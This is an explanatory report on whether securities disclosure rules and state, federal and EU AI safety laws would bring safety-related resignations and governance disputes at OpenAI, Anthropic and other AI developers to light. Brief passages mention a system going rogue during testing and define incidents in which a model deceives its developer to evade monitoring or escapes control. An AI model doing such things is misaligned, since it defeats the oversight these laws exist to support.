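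The company would probably not have had to file Sutskever's memo either, because it did not concern his departure. He wrote it before the crisis, about someone else's conduct, and sent it to three colleagues. Investors would have read that he had left the board but remained at the company.

D'Angelo would not have appeared in any report of a departure because he never left the board, and the rule would not have required an explanation from him or from the company. He voted to remove Altman, and Sutskever thought D'Angelo was most likely the person who had asked him for the memo. D'Angelo was also the only person who voted for the removal and then sat on the new three-member board that took Altman back.

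The table sets out how the rule would probably have applied to each director. These are readings of the rule, not official findings.

| Director | What happened | Would the company have owed a reason? | Who would have written its account | What a response letter could have added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | The board removed him | Only if it acted for cause | The old board, if it filed by Tuesday; otherwise probably the new one | A denial, and a complaint about the process |
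| Brockman | The board removed him; he then quit as president | Probably not | The same | He would probably have had no right to one |
| Toner | She gave up her seat in the settlement | Probably | The new leadership | Examples of what the board was not told |
| McCauley | She gave up her seat in the settlement | Probably | The new leadership | Managers' complaints and doubts about the nonprofit's control |
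| Sutskever | He changed sides, then left the board | Arguable | The new leadership | The contents of his memo, or why he changed his mind |
| D'Angelo | He stayed | No | Nobody | He would have had no right to one |

### Who would have drafted the first account

The deadlines would have favoured the side that won. The board removed Altman on Friday 17 November, and the following Thursday was Thanksgiving, so a Form 8-K would have been due on Friday 24 November. By then the old board had already agreed to go. If OpenAI had used all the time the rule allows, people working for Altman would have drafted the explanation of why he was dismissed.

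The old board could have prevented this by filing early. It had announced the removal within hours and could have filed the same statement on Monday. But the directors were negotiating with investors, looking for a chief executive and facing a staff revolt, so they seem unlikely to have added detail to a legal document that Altman could answer publicly.

If Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave notice as part of the agreement on Tuesday 21 November, the filing would have been due a week later, on Tuesday 28 November. By then, the chief executive they had tried to remove would have been back in charge of the lawyers who chose between Item 5.02(a) and Item 5.02(b) and wrote the brief description. The directors would have had no right to see the description before the day of the filing.

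Altman's and Taylor's messages to staff are the best guide to what the new leadership would have written in a securities filing. Both men wrote warmly about all three directors and did not mention what the directors had objected to. A filing would probably have been more careful, because it carries legal risks that a message to staff does not. SEC staff say that when a resignation depends on some other event, the filing should state the condition clearly. If the directors had agreed to resign only if the new board had certain members or opened an inquiry, investors could have learned something about the bargain.

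OpenAI could also have given an account that was true but unflattering to Toner. Sutskever testified that she had published an article in October 2023 that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic, and that he thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He had at one point supported removing her from the board. He also remembered her telling executives during the crisis that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. The rule lets the company choose how to describe the disagreement and lets the losing side reply, so OpenAI could have focused on these episodes. Toner would then have had to decide whether to use her reply to defend herself or to accuse Altman.

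### OpenAI's exit agreements

A right to reply is less useful to someone who has agreed not to criticise the company. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them for life from criticising the company. The agreements also forbade them to mention the restriction. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which for many was worth far more than their salary.

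Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should not have existed and that he had not known about it. Piper then published company documents, some with Altman's signature, that allowed OpenAI to take back vested equity. The company told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements and released most of them from their promise not to criticise it.

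In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employee agreements. They alleged that the agreements had made employees give up any reward for reporting wrongdoing to the SEC, and had required them to get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. An SEC rule forbids anyone, including companies not registered with the SEC, to obstruct people who want to report possible securities violations. In 2023, the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that waived whistleblower rewards.

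These agreements concerned employees, and there is no evidence that Toner or McCauley signed one. OpenAI would also have had less leverage over them because, according to the board's November 2023 statement, the independent directors held no equity. Sutskever did hold equity when he left, and he still had a financial interest in the company when he testified. He also believed that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. None of this shows that his testimony was slanted, and much of it was damaging to Altman, but a director who is also an employee can depend on the company financially long after leaving. Item 5.02 gives such a director a right to reply, but no protection if the reply breaches a contract.

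### Safety staff who left between 2024 and 2026

Most people who have left AI developers after working on safety were not directors. Their reasons vary, and some have not given any.

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 to found a company called Safe Superintelligence. He testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that seemed more suitable for a new company. He and Jan Leike had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on keeping future AI systems under human control. Leike resigned the same week as Sutskever but gave a different reason. He wrote on social media that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

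If a director of a registrant had resigned with those words, it would have been a clear case for a disagreement report. Leike was not a director, so Item 5.02(a) would not have applied. He led a research team and held none of the senior posts that Item 5.02(b) lists, so OpenAI would not have had to report his departure unless he was among its best-paid executive officers. Sutskever had been off the board for six months, so at most the company would have had to report the date he left as chief scientist.

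Rosie Campbell left OpenAI more because of a reorganisation than a quarrel. She worked on its AGI Readiness Team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence. She testified at the 2026 trial that the company told her in late 2024 it was dissolving the team. OpenAI offered the members a chance to find other jobs there, but she saw none that would let her do the work she cared about. She had also worried that the directors who joined after the crisis had less safety experience than those they replaced.

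Two resignations in February 2026 received wide attention. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, published a letter warning that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he did not accuse Anthropic of a specific safety failure. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in the *New York Times* that she had resigned as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She feared that advertising would give OpenAI an incentive to exploit what users confide to the chatbot. Hitzig objected to a company policy, but it is hard to say whether Sharma did.

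In July 2026, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told staff he was leaving. His announcement followed a reorganisation that merged the safety and research teams. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes a memo in which the chief research officer, Mark Chen, acknowledged that release cycles had become much shorter and that coordinating safety work was harder than ever. Chen thanked Heidecke and said the reorganisation would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in launch decisions. The article reports no explanation from Heidecke, who may have objected to the new structure or simply been ready to leave after five years.

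Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left in August after less than a year. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026) counted her departure among several high-profile exits "as safety concerns mount", a phrase that describes the timing and doesn't establish why she left.

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, published an essay in *The Atlantic* in October 2026 explaining why he quit (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wrote that his colleagues were smart and well-meaning, but that the company was "failing to achieve the level of care" he thought necessary as it hurried from one launch to the next. He cited its failure to stop an AI system from going rogue during testing, and argued that developers should copy the layered safeguards of nuclear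 power plants. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

Leike, Hitzig and Robinson made their objections public without a disclosure rule, so a filing would have added little. A rule could have made the most difference with Heidecke and Bakalar, whose reasons are unknown, but Item 5.02 would not have required OpenAI to give their reasons. Extending Item 5.02 to senior safety staff would have required the company to say whether it knew of a disagreement with them. In a case like Sharma's, the company might not have known what to disclose.

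### Exposed, distorted or missed

Item 5.02 would have improved the public record most in the cases of Toner and McCauley. OpenAI would probably have had to disclose in writing that they had left over a disagreement, and the two directors could have responded within days. The conflict was already public, but their response would have put the losing side's views on record before WilmerHale's summary became the standard account.

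The rule could also have led to official filings that misled readers. A filing that attributed the exits to a loss of trust would have been accurate, but it would not have told readers that some of the mistrust allegedly concerned safety checks. Sutskever's departure would have looked routine in a filing under Item 5.02(b), although he had written the longest known critique of the chief executive. A duty to disclose only safety disputes would make this problem worse, because OpenAI has consistently maintained that this dispute was not about safety.

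Much of the conflict would have stayed out of the filings because it took place while everyone was still in their posts. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the vote. He testified that he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, which happened after several directors left in quick succession for reasons he could not recall. Outsiders would have seen each exit in the filings, but would not have known that the departures had made it possible to remove the chief executive.

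During the crisis, the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, testified that he was very unhappy about the idea, that the other directors were much more supportive, and that the talks soon ended because of practical obstacles. A registrant generally has to report a merger only once it signs an agreement, and no director resigned over the proposal, so investors would not have learned of the plan or the disagreement through Form 8-K.

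## Which AI developers the securities rule covers and whom it misses

OpenAI did not have to explain its directors' departures in 2023 because it was private. By December 2026, several of its largest competitors, including Anthropic, were registrants. But Item 5.02 covers only a registrant's own directors and certain of its officers. At AI developers, much of the formal authority over safety belongs to other people, such as the trustees who elect Anthropic's board or the nonprofit committee that can halt an OpenAI release.

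### When the duty to file begins

A company that wants to go public files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, which describes the business to potential investors. It can first submit a draft for confidential review by SEC staff. The company normally doesn't have to file Form 8-K until the SEC declares the registration statement effective, shortly before trading starts.

Anthropic submitted a draft Form S-1 in June 2026 and published the form on 26 October. The SEC declared it effective on 18 November (Anthropic 2026), and the shares began trading the next day. If a director had resigned in protest on 17 November, Item 5.02 would not have applied. Anthropic would have had to correct its prospectus, the part of the registration statement that buyers receive, because investors can sue over a material error or omission in it. But no item in Form S-1 requires a company to say why a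 former director left.

Jay Kreps, a director of Anthropic, resigned in May, shortly before the company submitted its draft. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), reports the resignation and presumes that he had a conflict of interest, but mentions no disagreement. If Kreps had resigned in December instead, Anthropic would have had four business days to report it and would have had to decide whether a disagreement was part of the reason.

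A company can become a registrant without listing its shares. It must register once it has more than $10 million in assets and 2,000 shareholders of record, or 500 who are not "accredited investors", broadly people wealthy or expert enough to buy unregistered shares. The count leaves out employees who received their shares as pay, and a fund that invests for hundreds of people usually counts as one shareholder. A large start-up can therefore stay below the limit for years. Selling registered bonds to the public also creates a duty to report.

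### Where the main developers stand

Record share sales in 2026 brought two more developers under the rule. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion in June, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News.

| Developer | Status in December 2026 | Does Item 5.02 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed on the Nasdaq | Yes, since 18 November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Private, with a draft registration statement at the SEC | Not until a registration statement takes effect |
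| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a listed company | Only to SpaceX's directors and senior officers |
| Google DeepMind | Subsidiary of Alphabet, a listed company | Only to Alphabet's directors and senior officers |
| Meta and Microsoft | Listed in the United States | Yes |
| Safe Superintelligence | Private | No |
| Zhipu and MiniMax | Chinese developers listed in Hong Kong | No, but Hong Kong's rule on resignations does |
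| Alibaba | Chinese company listed in New York and Hong Kong | No, because it is a foreign private issuer |

OpenAI could come under the rule soonest, because it expects to be ready to list in 2027. Until it lists, its directors can leave without any filing.

### Who controls Anthropic

Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust fills four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board. The founders control the general shareholder vote, so they can fill the other three.

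The founders' 50.1% of that vote comes from a single Class F share, held by a holding company that the seven of them own. Lichtenberg (2026) describes the share's terms in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Anthropic cannot dilute the share's voting power by issuing more stock. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share ceases to exist if fewer than three founders remain in the holding company for 90 days.

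The trust also holds one Class T share, which has no expiry date. Four people serve as trustees, and a fifth seat is vacant. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. According to Anthropic, existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company.

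Accounts differ on how much the trust can do beyond choosing directors. A *Wall Street Journal* report, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), said that the trust could block important decisions and that its governing terms were still undisclosed four days before the Form S-1 came out. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), from the newsletter Popular AI, the Form S-1 states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy.

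Both descriptions could be right. The charter in force before the listing, loops notes, required Anthropic to tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The trustees could presumably object through the directors they had elected. A trust with this kind of power would have its most serious arguments with the company in private, before any director had to resign.

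The trust can be changed without the trustees' agreement. The original design had three routes for amendment, one of which did not need their consent, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). A large enough majority of stockholders could use this route, which Anthropic called a "failsafe". *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a blog post based on the 2024 charter, complained that the company had described its provisions only vaguely.

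The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which Anthropic says have no economic rights and vote only on certain limited matters. Stokel-Walker nevertheless describes the structure as very difficult to change because several groups would have to agree.

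### If a trustee quit in protest

Suppose one of the trustees resigns and sends Anthropic a letter saying that its directors are ignoring the trust's warnings about a new model. If she were a director, Anthropic would have to describe the disagreement and file the letter as an exhibit, but the rule doesn't cover trustees.

The trustee's resignation would probably not trigger Item 5.02, because she is neither a director nor an officer. One could argue that she counts as a director, because the Securities Exchange Act defines the term to include anyone "performing similar functions" for an organisation, so that companies cannot avoid the rules by giving board members a different title. But trustees elect directors, as shareholders do, rather than managing the company or supervising its managers themselves. The Form S-1's statement that trustees have no management authority would also support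 Anthropic if it chose not to file.

The form would miss changes like a trustee's departure in August 2026. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust that controls its*). Nothing suggests that he had a dispute with anyone, but a person responsible for choosing most of the board took a job under the managers whom that board supervises. Even if Anthropic had already been a registrant, Item 5.02 would not have required it to report his exit from the trust or his new job, which is not among the posts whose appointment a company must report.

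Securities law is much stricter about insiders' share dealings. On 27 November, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, used options to buy 830,000 shares at about $1.30 each and sold them the same day for around $75 million. *SEC Form 4* (Rao, 2026) lists the prices and the number of shares he still owned. Anthropic's trustees have no such trades to report because they have no financial stake in the company.

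Item 5.02 applies when the trust removes a director it elected, but the company would have to explain the removal only if the trust had acted for cause. If the trustees replaced a director because he supported a release they thought unsafe, or because he opposed one, Anthropic could report the removal without giving the reason. If the trust filled the seat without a shareholder meeting, the company would also have to report the appointment and name anyone who had an arrangement with the new director about the selection.

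### Other filing items and general materiality

If the founders and employees stripped the trust of its right to elect a majority of the board, at least one other item of Form 8-K would probably apply. Item 5.03 requires a company to report amendments to its charter or bylaws, unless it has already described them in the documents it sends shareholders before a vote. Item 1.01 covers important changes to a material contract outside the ordinary course of business, which might include an agreement between Anthropic and the trust. Item 5.01 covers a change in control.

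None of them covers a disagreement that leaves the trust's powers unchanged. A trustee could resign, and the others could choose a more agreeable replacement, without changing any document that Anthropic has to file. The founders could also fall out without anyone reporting it. Five of the seven are not on the board, and if one of those five left the founders' company in protest, Item 5.02 would apply only if they also gave up a senior post it covers. Anthropic would probably have to report a change in control if enough founders left for the Class F share to cease to exist.

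Disclosure under Item 8.01, which covers any other event, is voluntary. US securities law imposes no general duty to disclose material information as soon as it arises. A company can usually stay silent until a specific rule requires it to speak or its silence makes something it has said misleading.

The second possibility matters for Anthropic because the cover of its Form S-1 describes the trust as "an independent body of financially disinterested trustees" that helps keep the company true to its purpose. If three trustees quit because they believed the company had disregarded their advice, repeating this description without mentioning their exit could mislead investors. Anthropic would face that problem in its first annual report, due by the end of March 2027, or earlier if it described the trust in another document, so investors might not learn of the resignations until months later.

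Nasdaq's own rules are stricter. Except in unusual circumstances, a listed company must promptly disclose material information that would reasonably be expected to affect the value of its shares or influence investors' decisions. One trustee's protest might meet this test, because trustees elect most of the board and a serious quarrel among them could foreshadow a change in strategy. But one trustee cannot replace the directors alone, and some investors might expect higher profits from a weaker trust. The resignation of most of the trustees would be much harder to dismiss as immaterial.

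Even if the Nasdaq rule applied, it would give the trustee less than Item 5.02(a) gives a director. Anthropic could issue a press release in its own words and would not have to file her letter. Nasdaq itself enforces the rule, and courts have generally not let investors sue a company merely for breaking an exchange's rules.

### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

If OpenAI lists its shares, the registrant will presumably be OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company. Item 5.02 would then cover that company's directors, but not people who serve only on the board of its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation.

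If a director who sat on the boards of both OpenAI and the Foundation resigned from both over a release, Item 5.02 would require OpenAI to report her departure from the company's board and describe the disagreement. OpenAI would have nothing to report under that item if she left only the Foundation's board.

The rule would miss the people with the clearest responsibility for safety. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as an observer without a vote, according to Stokel-Walker. Keeping Kolter off the company's board is meant to protect his judgement from commercial pressure. It also means that if OpenAI were listed and he resigned because the company had resisted an order from his committee, Item 5.02 would not require the company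 to disclose anything.

Many disputes about releases may not reach either board. Under OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Anthropic's prospectus does not make clear who has the final say over a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board. If managers make these decisions, the people most likely to object are other managers and technical staff, and Item 5.02 never requires a company to report why they leave.

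A listing could also weaken the Foundation. The scholar Fried told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the state attorneys general to change their agreement with it. OpenAI would then owe investors more information about its directors, while the Foundation would have less power to overrule them.

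### Laboratories inside larger companies

At Alphabet and SpaceX, the rule applies only to the parent company's board. If an Alphabet director resigned because she thought Google DeepMind was releasing models too quickly, Alphabet would have to report the disagreement, since a subsidiary's work is part of the parent's operations. The rule would not require Alphabet to report a dispute within DeepMind unless it reached Alphabet's board and led a director to leave.

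Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, analyses the risks of more capable systems and recommends precautions. Serving on the council does not make someone a director of Alphabet. Even if every member resigned from it in protest, Alphabet would not have to file a disclosure unless one of them also left a post that Item 5.02 covers.

The head of a subsidiary can count as an executive officer of the parent if he makes policy for the whole group. If he knew that a director of the parent was resigning over a disagreement, the parent would have to describe the disagreement. But his own departure could go unreported unless he held one of the posts listed in Item 5.02(b) or was among the best-paid executives. The departures of most heads of safety could go unreported for the same reason.

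The general materiality standard is also less useful at a large, diversified company. A dispute that led Google DeepMind's safety staff to quit might matter to Alphabet's investors, but most of Alphabet's revenue comes from advertising. SpaceX launches rockets and sells satellite internet in addition to developing AI. Anthropic has no comparable business to limit the effect of a serious problem with its models, so the same dispute would more clearly be material there.

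Microsoft would not have to file under Item 5.02 if an OpenAI director resigned, because Microsoft's stake in OpenAI does not make that person a director of Microsoft.

### Foreign companies

Alibaba, which develops the Qwen family of AI models, has shares listed in New York but does not file Form 8-K because it is a foreign private issuer. The SEC created this category so that companies based abroad would not have to follow two complete sets of disclosure rules. A foreign company qualifies unless Americans hold more than half of its voting shares and at least one of these is true: most of its directors or executives are US citizens or residents, most of its assets are in the United States, or it runs its business mainly from there.

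These companies use Form 6-K to give American investors material information that they have published under their home country's law, filed with a foreign exchange or sent to shareholders. The form has no equivalent of Item 5.02(a). If a director resigned from Alibaba over a disagreement, Hong Kong's listing rules would require the company to announce the reasons the director gave, and the company would then submit the announcement in the United States on Form 6-K. A developer from a country without such a rule could tell investors much less.

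The annual report for foreign private issuers, Form 20-F, does ask about disagreements with a departing auditor. It has no similar question about directors.

A US developer could not easily use these lighter rules. Companies incorporated in Delaware, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, do not qualify. A company that moved its legal headquarters abroad would still not qualify if Americans owned and ran it.

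Zhipu and MiniMax, which have listed only in Hong Kong, do not report to the SEC. But on paper they have to disclose more about a chief executive's exit than Meta does, because Hong Kong's rule also covers chief executives.

### Roles and duties

The table shows how the rules would probably apply if each person left over a dispute about safety. It assumes that every US company listed, including OpenAI, is a registrant. Courts and regulators have not decided most of these cases.

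| Who leaves | Does Item 5.02 require a report? | Must the company give a reason? | What else might apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A director who resigns | Yes | Yes, if an executive officer knows of the disagreement | The director's right to file a response letter |
| A director whom the trust or the Foundation removes | Yes | Only if the removal is for cause | A report on the new director |
| A trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Probably not | No | The Nasdaq's disclosure rule and later descriptions of the trust |
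| An Anthropic founder who leaves the founders' company but stays in any other post | No | No | A change-of-control report if the Class F share ends |
| A member of OpenAI's safety committee with no seat on the company's board | No | No | General materiality |
| A member of a subsidiary's safety council | No | No | General materiality, which is weaker at a diversified parent |
| A chief executive who is not a director, or an operations chief | Yes | No | The ban on misleading statements, if the company offers a reason |
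| A head of safety who is not a named executive officer | No | No | General materiality |
| A director of a foreign private issuer | No | Only if its home rules require one | Form 6-K, for material information published at home |

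## What AI safety laws already make developers report

Item 5.02 would probably not cover a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, the chair of OpenAI's safety committee or most heads of safety. Several newer laws could in principle cover these people, because they apply to developers based on the models they train, whether or not the company is listed. These laws require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and some protect employees who raise concerns. A dispute about safety among those who run or oversee a developer could become known in any of these ways, but none of the laws requires the developer to report it.

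To compare the laws, suppose a large developer is about to release a model while tests of whether it could help someone build a biological weapon are still inconclusive. A director votes against the release, loses and resigns. A trustee and the head of safety also resign over the release. The company releases the model, and nothing goes wrong.

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties.

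These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The framework must cover internal governance, so a company might use it to identify the committee that approves releases, but the company doesn't have to disclose how that committee voted on a particular model. If the company materially changes its framework after a dispute, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it need not mention that anyone objected.

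When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. In the example, the public might learn that the weapons tests were inconclusive, which a brief Form 8-K could easily leave out. It would not learn that a director thought the results too weak to justify a release. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. If the company claimed that its board had unanimously judged the model safe, the state attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A summary that did not mention the board would be harder to penalise.

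Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as an injury caused by a developer losing control of a model. The fourth is when a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A disputed release does not fit any of the four. David Robinson complained that OpenAI had failed to stop a system from going rogue during testing, but that might not have been reportable either unless the system had hurt someone or deceived the company in this way.

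Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, by default every three months. A summary might contain the evidence behind an internal dispute, but it is confidential, and the law does not require developers to report who disagreed with the summary's conclusions.

### California's protection for whistleblowers

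The head of safety in the example has rights under SB 53 that the director and the trustee lack. The law protects "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. An exit agreement like those OpenAI used until 2024 should therefore not prevent a safety employee from going to the attorney general. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists.

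The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations.

Large developers must also let covered employees raise concerns anonymously within the company, and must give them monthly updates on the investigation. At least once a quarter, the company must share these concerns and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. This lets the board hear about a safety problem from the staff who found it, when it might otherwise hear only the chief executive's view.

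SB 53 does not help a director who learns of a concern this way and then fails to persuade the board, because serving as a director or trustee does not by itself make someone an employee. Directors and trustees could still write to the attorney general, but the law would not protect them if the company accused them of breaching confidentiality.

The public will see little of what employees report. Their reports are exempt from California's public records law, although the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, or federal and state agencies. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of these reports, using only anonymised and combined information.

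### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and its final amendments in March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act copies most of SB 53's definitions but gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. As in California, the disputed release would not count as an incident.

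Large developers must also file a statement identifying their main owners. A private company must name everyone with an interest of at least 5%, but a publicly traded company must name only those with at least 50%. OpenAI would have to name its Foundation and Microsoft. Anthropic probably would not have to name the Long-Term Benefit Trust, because the trust has no right to the company's profits. The law does not specifically require either company to name its directors or trustees, so the departure of one would not by itself make the statement outdated.

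The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that California's law protects whistleblowers, while New York's adds a register of developers. Safety staff in New York must instead rely on the state's general labour law, which protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

The RAISE Act lets the new office consider further reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The Act's examples include information about what happened after an incident. It is uncertain whether this power covers a duty to report governance disputes. If it does, New York might be able to create one without passing another law.

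Illinois enacted its law, SB 315, in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as using the same template as the California and New York laws and adding a mandatory independent audit. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays the audits until 2028. The Illinois law has the same 72-hour deadline for incident reports as New York's, and its whistleblower protections closely follow California's.

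The audit is the part of the state laws most likely to uncover a dispute. Each year, an outside firm with no financial interest in the developer must check whether the developer has complied with the law's safety framework and transparency requirements. The firm must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for its safety framework have been given enough power to carry it out. A good auditor would therefore want to know if the head of safety had resigned because managers kept overruling her. The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, but may redact trade secrets and certain other sensitive information.

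But if the framework let the board decide on releases, and the board approved this one by majority vote, an auditor could find that the company had followed its own procedure. The law does not require the auditor to record dissent. An annual audit might also appear many months after a resignation. The SEC requires a listed company that changes its financial auditor to disclose any disagreements with the former one, but SB 315 would not require the same of a developer that replaced its safety auditor.

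### The European Union

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS's comparison of nine approaches to regulating frontier models, concludes that the EU's rules cover more models and a wider set of harms than any US state's.

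The code gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Reports go to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

The code also deals with governance more directly than the state laws do. Developers must define who oversees and who manages severe risks at each level of the company. They must give the AI Office their full safety framework, and any update to it, within five business days of confirming it. If the developer in the example took responsibility for releases away from its safety committee after the dispute, the AI Office could learn of the change within about a week, but not necessarily the reason for it. The code encourages a culture in which staff can challenge decisions, but it does not require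 developers to report those challenges.

EU law gives directors who want to speak to a regulator more protection than the state laws do. The EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it protects board members, including non-executive directors, as well as employees. However, it covers people who report breaches of the law, so it may not protect a director who reports a release that is lawful but that the director considers reckless. It is also unclear how far the directive would help a director of an American company whose board meets in California.

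### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has been considering a national law, the FRONTIER Act, that would replace much of this state regulation. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors from both parties (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In early September, the bill was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

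The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. It defines these incidents more broadly than the states do. Losing control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt, and so would unauthorised access to its weights, the numerical values that determine how it responds. The incident Robinson complained about might be reportable under this bill, but the disputed release still would not be.

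Large developers would have to join a federal register and disclose their owners, using the same 5% and 50% thresholds as New York. They would also need an annual audit much like the one in Illinois.

The bill goes further for the largest developers, defined as those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. They would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess, among other things, whether their "governance policies and practices" are adequate to control catastrophic risk. The assessors would have access to the company's staff and unredacted records. At least every six months, they would send a report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, and certify that it omitted no material information.

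Of all these proposals and laws, this assessment requirement comes closest to making someone tell the government about a safety dispute. An assessor who learned that a director, a trustee and the head of safety had all resigned over one release could hardly judge the company's governance adequately without discussing the resignations. The account would come from the assessor, whereas a disagreement report would come from the company. But the assessor would still have to decide that the dispute mattered, and the Commerce Department might not receive the report until months after the release.

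The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protections. Members of the public could report incidents confidentially to the Commerce Department, and presumably so could employees, but the bill would not stop a company from firing an employee who did. The bill would also override state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. New York would then probably lose its power to add a duty to report disputes, though California's whistleblower protections might survive.

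### OpenAI's commitments to two states

OpenAI has further obligations because it began as a charity. Under the commitments it made to Delaware and California in 2025, it must give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant governance changes.

If OpenAI planned to reduce the powers of its Safety and Security Committee after a dispute, it would probably have to tell the attorney general first. That notice could be more useful than a Form 8-K because it would reach an official with legal authority over the nonprofit before the change happened. But if the committee's chair resigned in protest and OpenAI appointed a successor, the company could reasonably argue that it owed no notice. The commitment also does not specifically require OpenAI to report when the committee halts a release or when managers resist that order.

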